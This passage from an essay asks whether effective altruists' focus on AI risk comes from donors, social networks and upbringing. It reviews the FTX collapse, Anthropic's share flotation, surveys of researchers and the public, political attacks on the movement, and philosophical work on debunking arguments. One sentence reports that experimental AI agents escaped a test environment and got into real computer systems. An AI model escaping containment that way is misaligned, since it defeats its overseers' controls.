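Donors can also discourage critics, usually without trying to. The best-known evidence is Cremer and Kemp's experience before publication, which concerns what researchers feared funders would do, not what funders did. This influence is the hardest to measure because there is no record of the critiques that nobody wrote.

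A researcher could learn more from an anonymous survey asking grant recipients whether they had held back a criticism in the past year and which funder they had in mind. jenn (2025) returned to the subject of large donors in the Effective Altruism Forum post *The funding conversation we left unfinished* because AI workers were getting rich and planning to give to the movement's causes.

### The collapse of FTX

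FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the Future Fund closed with it. The cause was fraud at the exchange, not a change of mind about AI. The closure therefore resembles a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one factor and so helps to reveal its effect. If members' concern depended closely on the money, it should have weakened, but AI's ratings kept rising through 2024.

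The result is less impressive because OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after the bankruptcy, and millions of people saw for themselves how far AI had come. The loss of money may have lowered AI's ratings while ChatGPT raised them by more, in which case the surveys would show only the net increase.

The field still had money after losing one donor. In the month FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy made its large grant to the Center for AI Safety and gave $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center, another safety group. Tallinn's fund spent about $7 million on AI safety in 2022 and about $30 million in 2023. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* lists several grant-makers that started in 2023, four of which planned to give a combined $8.5–9.7 million that year. Its author couldn't tell how much of this was new money. The sums were small compared with what Bankman-Fried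 had promised, but students could still find fellowships in AI safety.

The effects of funding also outlast the funding. Somebody who took up AI safety in June 2022 because of an FTX grant could easily have still been working on it at the time of the 2024 survey. The FTX scandal also drove some people out of the movement, which would have raised AI's average rating if those who left cared less about AI than those who stayed.

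The episode counts against a crude version of the money explanation, in which members' opinions follow the latest large donor. The Future Fund lasted nine months, and members' ratings of AI had been rising for years before it opened. The episode is much weaker evidence about whether steady funding from Moskovitz and Tuna shaped opinion over a decade, since that funding never stopped.

Biosecurity would make a useful comparison because it also lost FTX money but had no equivalent to ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If support for biosecurity fell after FTX's collapse while support for work on AI risk rose, that would suggest that money mattered and that ChatGPT hid the effect of the lost funding on AI work. But fading memory of the Covid pandemic could also explain the fall in support for biosecurity.

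### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, several of whom had close ties to effective altruism. Tallinn led its first funding round, and Moskovitz took part. The company went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion.

Like Bankman-Fried, Anthropic's founders were interested in effective giving well before they were rich. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, says that two of them, Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, discussed which charitable causes could do the most good on a car journey when they were doctoral students. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, mentions a 2010 post that Amodei wrote for GiveWell's blog about his 2009 donations.

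All seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. That would be worth $112 billion at the offer price. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, points out that the company's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They aren't legally binding, and the founders haven't settled when they will give, how much, or to whom.

Employees' pledges look firmer. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a scheme in which the company matches the shares they pledge to charity, at three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer staff. Canelakes cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, which would bring about $53 billion in matching shares at a share price of $95. A tenth of the employees' own pledges would exceed the $2 billion or so that more than 70 effective giving organisations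 moved in 2025. Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion a few days after the flotation, into a fund it owns.

These figures move with the share price, which swung by more than $30 within three days of trading. Most shareholders can't sell for up to 180 days, and the co-founders may have to wait a year to sell most of their shares. Employees can also put their gifts in donor-advised funds, which give the donor an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on.

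Much of the money may never reach effective altruist causes, let alone AI safety. Anthropic expects to keep paying for its own safety research directly, and has mentioned AI's effects on jobs as one possible use for its fund. It has promised $50 million to San Francisco Bay Area non-profits, and the first recipients included a food bank and a firefighters' toy programme. Peter Singer hopes the new donors will tackle extreme poverty, and the head of the Wild Animal Initiative, a research charity, expects "quite a bit" of the money to go to animals.

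The new wealth can't explain why AI's ratings rose between 2015 and 2024, because almost nobody could spend it yet. It could still affect what the movement does next. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that members were planning around the money a year before the flotation. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics, reasoned in December 2025 that a donor's money was worth more now, before the charities had plenty from other donors. The article discloses that Kaufman had donated to Transformer's publisher.

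### Whether the movement is now too soft on AI companies

Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists are now too closely tied to AI companies to oppose the industry, and are too willing to let AI inherit the future. Williams wants humanists to lead the opposition instead.

Williams complains that the movement's ties to the industry stop it from acting on the danger, which is almost the reverse of the older charge about money. Critics used to say that technology fortunes made effective altruists worry too much about AI, and some add that groups with the same backers manufactured concern among the public. The older charge implies that less technology money would mean less concern about AI, while Williams's complaint implies that it would mean more opposition to the companies.

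Money made at Facebook and Skype could have helped make AI risk a leading cause, and money from Anthropic could now affect which remedies members prefer. Someone with friends and savings in an AI company can sincerely believe that AI might kill everyone and still find safety research more appealing than a ban. Those ties would then affect what members propose rather than how highly they rate the cause.

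People move between the movement's institutions and AI companies. Karnofsky went from running Open Philanthropy to working at Anthropic, and Carlsmith followed in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. Before publishing a post about the move, Carlsmith showed it to the communications staff of both organisations, though the views in it were Carlsmith's own. This is ordinary courtesy between employers, but it illustrates how close the two organisations are.

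Effective altruists themselves worry that this financial conflict of interest will lead people who expect Anthropic's money to criticise it gently, save their harshest words for OpenAI, or favour policies that happen to suit Anthropic. Some of the money may also go to the organisations that test Anthropic's models.

Williams's complaint about handing the future to AI concerns values more than interests. It gets a little support from the EA Survey, where respondents who rated AI highly also tended to expect most future value to come from digital minds. But someone can expect digital minds to matter enormously without wanting them to replace us, and a person who feared losing that future might be especially keen to slow AI development.

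The best reply to the charge of softness is that people with ties to the movement's funders criticize Anthropic in public. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety led a statement about the risks the company was taking. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have signed it. The centre led the statement even though it had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic.

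But the statement is weaker evidence about effective altruists in general. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the centre, has warned in the same magazine as Williams that utilitarians at AI companies endanger humanity, so he is closer to an ally of Williams than an example of the movement Williams criticises.

Tallinn is a better counterexample. He has invested in Anthropic, yet his priorities as a donor include efforts to restrict AI, such as speed limits, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a post by a writer well known among rationalists, credits the company with a relatively strong safety culture but calls it inadequate. Mowshowitz also thought a bill Anthropic had drafted was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

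Some donors have tried to reduce their conflict of interest. Pollard reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake in Anthropic to a non-profit in 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from it. This addresses the suspicion of greed but doesn't remove the conflict, because the non-profit will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well, and people may want that as much as others want to get rich. Anthropic employees who say their shares hardly affect their judgement may be right, but it is hard for them to tell.

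*Incoming money integrity and collective action problems*, a forum post, asks charities not to overwhelm Anthropic's staff with separate pitches or mislead them to win donations. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't address Williams's worry, because a charity could be completely honest with an Anthropic employee and still decide that it was a bad time to call for the company to shut down.

Williams's charge is easier to test than the older one because donors haven't given most of the money yet. Researchers could record now what safety groups say about Anthropic and OpenAI when the companies do similar things, and which groups support a ban on superintelligence. After the gifts arrive in 2027, they could check whether the groups that received the most had softened towards Anthropic more than the others had. They would have to allow for donors choosing groups that were already friendly, and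 for charities that became more polite to Anthropic in 2025, when they first heard the money was coming.

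## Whether people outside the movement reach the same conclusion

If effective altruists worry about AI because of their backgrounds, friends and donors, we would expect most people who share none of these not to worry about it. If those people worry too, the movement's social make-up is not needed to explain, at least, the belief that AI is dangerous.

But effective altruists also think AI risk deserves about as much money and work as global poverty, or more. Someone can agree about the danger and still prefer to pay for bed nets, perhaps because they think nobody knows how to make AI safe. Nearly all the evidence on outsiders' views is about the danger. Their agreement is also less informative if they got the idea from effective altruists.

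### Warnings older than the movement

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in a 1960 essay that "the dominance of the machine" would come "nearer and nearer" as machines became more capable. Victor Zhenyi Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, reads this as suggesting that capable machines might question human control and try to reverse it. Wiener also worried that a machine would pursue a purpose its makers had given it but did not really want.

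Five years later the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He said the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Wiener and Good made most of the modern case for AI risk more than 40 years before Giving What We Can existed, so the idea can't depend on the movement or its donors. But both were mathematicians who knew early computers well, which fits the view that the worry appeals to technical people. Their work also isn't independent confirmation of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's, because both later writers built on Good's argument. For decades hardly anyone acted on the warnings, so a strong argument was evidently not enough to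 turn AI risk into a cause while computers were weak and nobody was paying for the work.

### What AI researchers think

AI Impacts, a research group with ties to the AI safety community, has surveyed machine-learning researchers four times since 2016. For the 2023 survey, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, offered to pay them, and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15%. The median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5%, or 10% on one version of the question. On another version the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), so some respondents must have given much higher figures.

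Only about a tenth of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and those who had thought about the subject a little or very little also gave a median of 5%. Worried researchers may have been more likely to answer, but that doesn't explain the 5%.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them take an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI could cause it. His worry is reasonable, since someone who has never considered a question may say 5% because zero sounds dogmatic. So although the respondents who had barely thought about the subject are good evidence that activists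 didn't skew the survey, their answers are weak evidence about the risk.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), a team at University College London, describe a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which they believe is the largest so far. They wanted to know whether a public debate full of extreme promises and threats reflected researchers' own opinions. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought the two were roughly equal and 9% saw more risks. The team also asked an open-ended question about what worried respondents most about AI. Karanam, a member of the team, writes that the replies from more than 90 countries told "a very different story" from the headlines about AI "doomers".

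AI Impacts points out that only 4% of the people the UCL team contacted responded, and that the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. AI Impacts is defending its own survey, but a response rate of 4% could heavily bias the results in either direction.

The two surveys are compatible. A researcher can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about disinformation, which is already happening. AI Impacts asked how likely a catastrophe is, while the UCL team's question was closer to asking which of AI's possible harms should take priority. Taken literally, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive today, far more than malaria would cause in a century at its current rate. Yet most AI researchers don't work on reducing that risk. They may not take their estimates literally, or they may doubt that their work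 would help.

The UCL team collected its answers in the summer of 2024, before much of the progress that has since changed people's minds, so researchers may be more worried now. The more recent *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 international experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants typically see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. The experts gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance each of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. However, a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic, and a single hurricane can cause that much damage. The result therefore supports concern about AI in general more than concern about extinction.

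Researchers who know more about AI safety tend to worry more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 78% of the experts it surveyed thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned. Learning the arguments may convince people, but people who already find the subject worrying are also more likely to read about it. The same selection problem makes the movement's own surveys hard to interpret.

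### Specialists and generalist forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament to compare specialists with "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars. The 169 participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, with prizes for persuasive explanations. The table compares their estimates with two others. The questions and dates differ, so only large gaps between the estimates are informative.

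| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists in the same tournament | 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | 5% (10% on one version) |
| 59 attendees at a meeting of leaders in existential risk and AI safety | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |

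The people closest to the movement are the most worried, as a sociological explanation would predict. The tournament's specialists were not really outsiders, since about 42% of the experts, across all the risks it covered, had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with about 9% of the superforecasters.

Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. The institute later brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and had them spend eight weeks studying each other's reasons. The worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at around 20%, and the sceptics at around 0.1%. This is some evidence against the view that the arguments would persuade most fair-minded people who studied them. But when the institute asked about the next thousand years, the two groups gave much closer estimates of the chance of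 a very bad outcome, so part of the disagreement was about how soon AI would transform the world.

The superforecasters have been less reliable on AI than on politics. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. This is a reason to give the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate less weight, but it doesn't show that the movement's leaders are right about 25%.

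### What the public thinks

Many Americans worry about AI risk, though few have much in common with the average effective altruist. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports an online poll of 2,064 adults, which the research company Public First ran for *Politico* on 13–15 September 2026. Seventeen per cent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, a total of 63%. The total was 70% among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% among Donald Trump's voters.

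It seems unlikely that a sixth of Americans really expect AI to wipe out humanity, because people who believed that would presumably want it stopped almost regardless of the consequences. Only 48% of the whole sample wanted to pause development, while 31% wanted it to continue. Many people probably choose "almost certain" to express strong disapproval, so the poll is better evidence of widespread unease than of how likely people think extinction is.

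Other polls from the same weeks found similar unease. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which eight in ten respondents wanted AI kept under human control.

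But many of these people aren't worried about quite the same thing as effective altruists. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Effective altruists worry about misuse too, but most of the theory they took from Bostrom and Yudkowsky is about AI that nobody can control.

Rethink Priorities asked Americans in 2023 which of five threats was most likely to cause human extinction, and about 42% chose nuclear war, while only about 4% chose AI. Public opinion may have changed since then. *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) found that around 40% of students at Harvard agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Students who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to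 agree, which fits the idea that familiarity with the technology makes the danger easier to believe. Neither poll asked whether AI deserves more effort than poverty, malaria or climate change, and the students could call AI risk a priority without giving anything up.

There is less evidence from outside the United States and Britain. Before ChatGPT appeared, researchers asked 1,245 people in Switzerland whether they feared that a superintelligence would emerge and robots would take power. Eleven per cent feared it very much and 37% a little. Among 327 leaders in business, government, science and education, the figures were 2% and 23%. This is the opposite of what one would expect if concern about AI were mainly a fashion among educated elites. But only 12% of the public chose AI surpassing human intelligence as the AI risk that concerned them most.

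The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) describes a survey of 933 Australians, 94% of whom expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about one in 30 million per flight. People can demand such high safety standards without believing that AI is likely to kill anyone, just as most airline passengers expect to land safely.

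### Showing people the arguments

Experiments, unlike polls, can test whether the case for AI risk persuades people who haven't sought it out. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, who read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks, but no less concerned about present harms. Every group worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

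Ordinary people respond to the idea even when they see only a headline, which contains hardly any argument. This fits the view that hearing about a risk makes people worry at least as well as it fits the view that good reasons persuade them. The result also weakens Gebru and Torres's complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, at least for public opinion. Such talk could still draw funding and legislation away from those harms.

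*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* matched the answers that 89 people gave before and after a public event on AI risk at Harvard. The median attendee arrived thinking that the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%, roughly ten times the estimate of AI researchers in 2023. Because attendees were already so concerned, any change in their opinions is weak evidence of how sceptics would react.

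A better experiment would randomly assign people to read the best case for AI risk, the best case against it, or both, and then give them real money to divide between AI safety, malaria prevention and climate change. If people with no ties to the movement gave much more to AI safety after reading both cases, and did so again six months later, that would be strong evidence that the arguments can explain why people prioritize AI risk as well as why they fear it.

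### The charge that effective altruists manufactured the alarm

Agreement among outsiders counts for less if the movement produced it. In September 2026, after several leaders of AI companies had called for slower development, officials in the Trump administration began to say that the movement had produced such agreement. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to Trump, accused groups with links to effective altruism of forming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" to push for regulation. Trump called the fear of AI a hoax. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, adds that Sacks suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose departure had set off new calls for reform. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump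 administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, describes how the administration cast effective altruists as the enemy on social media.

A memo then began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that a Trump political adviser from outside the White House wrote it. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families", and named the Amodeis among the people behind it.

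All of this comes from people with a stake in the argument. The administration opposes most regulation of AI because it fears losing a race with China. Sacks has extensive investments in AI, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) by the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government and is not neutral about Sacks.

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, published a more detailed account in October. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" to win support for a government-imposed slowdown. On 21 July, OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental AI agents had escaped a test environment and got into real computer systems. Two days later, Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act", and Jay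 Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended version of another AI bill. Anthropic's side is among the largest contributors to both men. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to slow automated AI development.

Two non-profits, Guidelight and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. Justin Wang reports that Guidelight's Page Hedley was at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and worked at Longview Philanthropy, and that some of Encode's funders have links to the movement. These connections are real and relevant, but some of the others he lists are weak. For example, he counts the time that Guidelight's Steven Adler spent at the Roots of Progress Institute as a tie to effective altruism, although the institute exists to promote technological progress.

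There is evidence that people with ties to effective altruism helped organise the response, and donors sympathetic to the movement paid for many of the groups involved, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that they invented the danger. The agents had already escaped, and the sequence of events fits people reacting quickly to bad news at least as well as it fits a plan. The congressmen may have had drafts ready, which would not be unusual, since lobbyists on every issue prepare bills and wait for a good moment.

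Justin Wang also notes that Hedley advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. The institute's tournament produced the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, and a group set up to manufacture alarm would have had good reason not to publish such a low figure.

People inside the movement mostly didn't address whether the public's concern is independent, and answered other parts of the attack instead. Singer pointed to the movement's record on global health and said that most people who know what it stands for support it. Olvera wrote that many members, including some who work on AI safety, don't believe AI will kill everyone. Anthropic's leaders have distanced themselves from the movement, and Daniela Amodei told Wired, "I don't identify with that terminology."

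Curi and Caputo mention a better reply, which is that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have also called for AI development to slow down. They run rival companies and don't speak for effective altruism. But Musk recommended Bostrom's book in 2014, and Hassabis met Thiel through Yudkowsky's institute, so they came across these ideas in some of the same places. The Express Tribune reports that about half of the people in the *Politico* poll thought AI leaders who warn of extinction mean it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

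Some of the movement's supporters, like its opponents, credit it with getting people to take AI risk seriously. Nadav Brandes, the geneticist who came round to AI safety, told the news agency AFP, in a report that eNCA republished, that "without those pioneers" nobody would take the issue very seriously today. If he is right, the movement can't cite public concern as independent evidence for its view.

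Shared influences can make a large survey much less informative than its size suggests. Suppose 1,000 people estimate a risk, and their errors have a correlation of 0.1 with one another because they follow the same news. Their average is then only about as reliable as the average of ten people who judged independently, since 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.1) is roughly 10. Nobody knows the real correlation for AI risk, but even a small one could have this effect on a survey of thousands.

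Some evidence suggests that the public didn't simply follow the summer's warnings. Quinnipiac University Poll asked in March 2026 whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers in September were almost the same, with 53% expecting more harm. The question wasn't about extinction, which people could have come to fear more in the meantime. Forlini writes that anti-AI sentiment seems to have grown since the administration began its attacks, and cites the *Politico* poll. But that poll ended on 15 September, the week the attacks began, so it can't show their effect.

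### AI safety and AI ethics as separate networks

Researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination and surveillance, may be the most useful outsiders to consult. They understand the technology, distrust the companies that build it, and mostly work apart from the safety researchers whom effective altruists fund.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measure how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, used lists of keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics, and mapped the co-authorships. Among people with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. The figure rose to 85.8% when they removed the 100 best-connected authors, and to 90.7% when they removed the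 top 400. More than 85% of the links between the groups came from 5% of papers.

The division is a little less sharp than this sounds. About half of the authors with two or more papers had work that matched keywords from both lists. The study also recorded collaborations rather than beliefs, and authors who write on the same topic can have different outlooks.

Many ethics researchers agree with Gebru and Torres that the focus on extinction is a distraction. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Victor Zhenyi Wang recalls that Kamala Harris made a similar point at the British government's AI summit in 2023, when she asked whether a deepfake made by an abusive partner was not "existential" for the woman it threatened. If most ethics researchers had instead independently decided that AI might cause human extinction, that would be much better evidence of the risk than another open letter from safety researchers.

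AI ethics and AI safety researchers disagree about priorities, and someone can put other problems first while thinking extinction is possible. Roytburg and Miller note that both groups object to companies developing AI without restraint. Researchers could survey AI ethicists who have never written a paper with anyone in AI safety, asking how likely they think a catastrophe is and, separately, how they would divide a budget between AI, poverty and climate change. The ethicists might agree with effective altruists more about the likelihood of catastrophe than about the budget.

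## Whether the social origin of a belief counts against it

If a sociological explanation is largely right, most effective altruists who put AI first do so because of the people they met, the jobs on offer and the donors who funded those jobs. AI could still be as dangerous as they think. Even Cremer and Kemp, who consider the founding outlook of existential risk studies unrepresentative, wrote that this doesn't make it wrong. But many people feel that a belief with such a history deserves less trust, and philosophers have tried to work out when they are right.

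### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false solely by where the belief came from. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a politician who takes a position on gun control only because voters would otherwise reject her. Her motive is not evidence that the position is wrong. If the position had cost her campaign money instead, we might admire her courage, but her courage would not be evidence that she was right. Similarly, effective altruists who reluctantly came to focus on AI risk are unlikely to have been fooling themselves for comfort, but their reluctance doesn't show that AI is dangerous.

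Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, connects the genetic fallacy with a distinction that philosophers have widely accepted since the 1930s, between how someone came to hold an idea and what justifies it. By this standard, the descent from eugenics that Gebru and Torres trace has no bearing on whether AI could kill everyone.

However, what causes a belief can also be a good reason for it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) imagines believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory explains the belief and also supports it. In Klement's version, someone believes there is a cat on the mat because they see it in good light from a few feet away. Beliefs formed like this are nearly always true, so their origin counts in their favour.

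It is much harder to use a belief's origin to show that it is false. Klement points out that even a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right half the time. A critic who wanted to infer AI's safety from how effective altruists came to fear it would have to show that young graduates who like computers and moral philosophy are usually wrong about such things, which nobody has shown.

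Most critics need only the weaker conclusion that effective altruists aren't justified in being so confident. Philosophers call this kind of argument a debunking argument.

### Cohen's argument about upbringing

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen grew up in a communist family in Montreal and remained a committed egalitarian. In the lecture *Paradoxes of Conviction* (Cohen, 2000), he describes choosing Oxford over Harvard in 1961 because moving to Europe sounded more exciting. At Oxford he learned to separate statements that are true purely because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", from those that are true because of how the world is. Harvard's leading philosopher, Willard Van Orman Quine, denied that anyone could draw this distinction. Cohen worked hard at Quine's arguments and decided they were bad.

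Later he noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly agreed with Quine, while those from Oxford mostly didn't. He couldn't believe this was a coincidence. In some sense he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, and that was no reason to think it sound.

Something similar could happen to an effective altruist. A student joins the AI reading group that happens to meet at their university, and five years later thinks AI is the world's most important problem. An equally clever friend at another university joins a group that raises money for bed nets, and still puts poverty first.

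Cohen turned his worry into an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. It isn't rational to believe one thing rather than another if you know that you have no good reason to.
2. You have no good reason to if you can't justifiably think that your grounds are better than those of the people who disagree.
3. Many people can see that they hold a belief because of their upbringing or education, and not because their grounds are better than those of people who disagree.
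4. So those people's beliefs are irrational.

Cohen wasn't sure the argument was sound, because we don't usually think of such people as irrational, but he found it hard to say where it went wrong.

Few people would dispute that we need a good reason to prefer one belief to another. The premise about comparing grounds is less secure, because whether it holds depends on who disagrees. Cohen himself says that someone raised to believe the earth is round needn't worry that other parents might have taught them it was flat, since the evidence for a round earth is overwhelming. An effective altruist can say something similar, with less confidence, about a critic who has never read the case for AI risk.

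This would be harder to say about the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment, who studied the worried group's reasons for weeks and still weren't persuaded. Neither group helps its case by claiming to know deeper arguments for its view than outsiders do. Cohen considered that answer and rejected it, because the other side presumably knows equally deep arguments for its own.

Boot, in a reply also called *Paradoxes of Conviction*, argues that people can reasonably think they have better grounds than those who disagree with them, while admitting that nobody has proved it. Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein disagreed about the nature of physical reality, and neither was irrational. The argument is a good defence against the charge of irrationality, but it doesn't help a donor decide which of two reasonable groups to believe.

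If neither side has better grounds, the sceptics have as much reason to doubt themselves as the worried group does. The sceptics put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and the worried group puts it at 20%, so the average is about 10%. Someone who thinks the low estimate should count for more could use the geometric mean, about 1.4%. Even a 1.4% chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to about 110 million expected deaths. So Cohen's argument could make effective altruists less certain and still leave them with a strong reason to work on AI.

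Boot's main objection is to the premise that upbringing makes the difference. People may now hold a belief for different reasons than those that first led them to it. A researcher may have taken up AI safety because a friend did, but still worry about AI because of experiments they have run since. Many members have also changed their top cause, so their first influences evidently didn't fix their priorities.

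But the Oxford and Harvard students Cohen wrote about had already reflected on the question, and most still ended up agreeing with their teachers. Reflection is reassuring only if it sometimes leads people to disagree with those around them. In effective altruism, some people who come to disagree probably leave, so it is hard to know how often reflection leads to disagreement.

### When an influence is evidence of error

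Nearly all our beliefs depend partly on where we grew up and whom we met. If that were enough to undermine them, we would have to give up nearly all of them. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) therefore tries to distinguish harmful influences from harmless ones.

Vavova imagines that you take part in an experiment. You watch a short video, read some data on whether pets help chronically ill old people, and go home convinced that they do. The experimenters then email you to say that hidden cues in the video made half the participants read the data as favourable, but they won't tell you whether you were in that half. You can't reply that pets do help, that you believe they help, and that you were therefore in the other half, because that would rely on the judgement the email has given you reason to doubt. The experimenters also know that somebody might have primed them without their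 noticing, but they have no particular reason to think so, whereas you know there is a 50% chance that you were primed.

Vavova's rule is that you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about it. "Independent" means setting aside the belief and the arguments for it while you judge how reliable you are. How far to revise, and in which direction, depends on what influenced the belief.

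Every group has some typical age and education, so knowing that effective altruists are mostly young graduates isn't like getting the email. A critic would still have to explain why young graduates would misjudge AI. The fear of offending funders that Cremer reported is closer to the email case, because it gives members a reason to think they hear fewer objections than exist. They can recognise this without taking a view on AI, and it suggests that their estimates of the risk are too high. Other influences push estimates down. Karnofsky wondered whether he had dismissed AI risk in 2012 partly because low-status people believed in it, and anyone who finds that bias in themselves should worry more about AI.

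The rule also excludes the double counting in Karnofsky's account, where the community's noticing AI risk early counted as evidence of its good judgement about AI risk. Members can still cite predictions about AI's progress that outsiders can score.

White explains Cohen's worry differently. He thinks a belief's origins are disturbing only because they draw attention to disagreement, in this case with clever people at Harvard. Vavova answers that if a dictator had brainwashed everybody, nobody would disagree, but we would still have reason to distrust our beliefs. This seems right, and it means that agreement within a movement, or even across a whole country, doesn't remove the worry if everyone got the idea from the same few sources.

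But White also warns that if we had to prove our own reliability before believing anything, without using any belief in doubt, we could never believe anything. Vavova agrees, which is why the rule requires a positive reason to suspect error. A critic who says "you would think that, you live in Berkeley" therefore has to add some evidence that living in Berkeley makes people wrong. Effective altruists don't have to show that they are free of bias before anyone listens to them.

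### What a group's agreement is worth

An outsider who hears that a group of clever people fears AI has to decide how much more to worry. That depends on how likely the group would be to believe in the danger if it were real, compared with how likely it would be to believe in it anyway. The numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose the outsider starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. Imagine 1,000 possible dangers like this one, of which 100 are real. If the group has a 90% chance of believing in a real danger and a 10% chance of believing in an unreal one, it will believe in about 90 of the 100 real dangers and 90 of the 900 unreal ones. Half of the dangers it believes in are real, so learning that the group believes in this one should raise the outsider's estimate to 50%.

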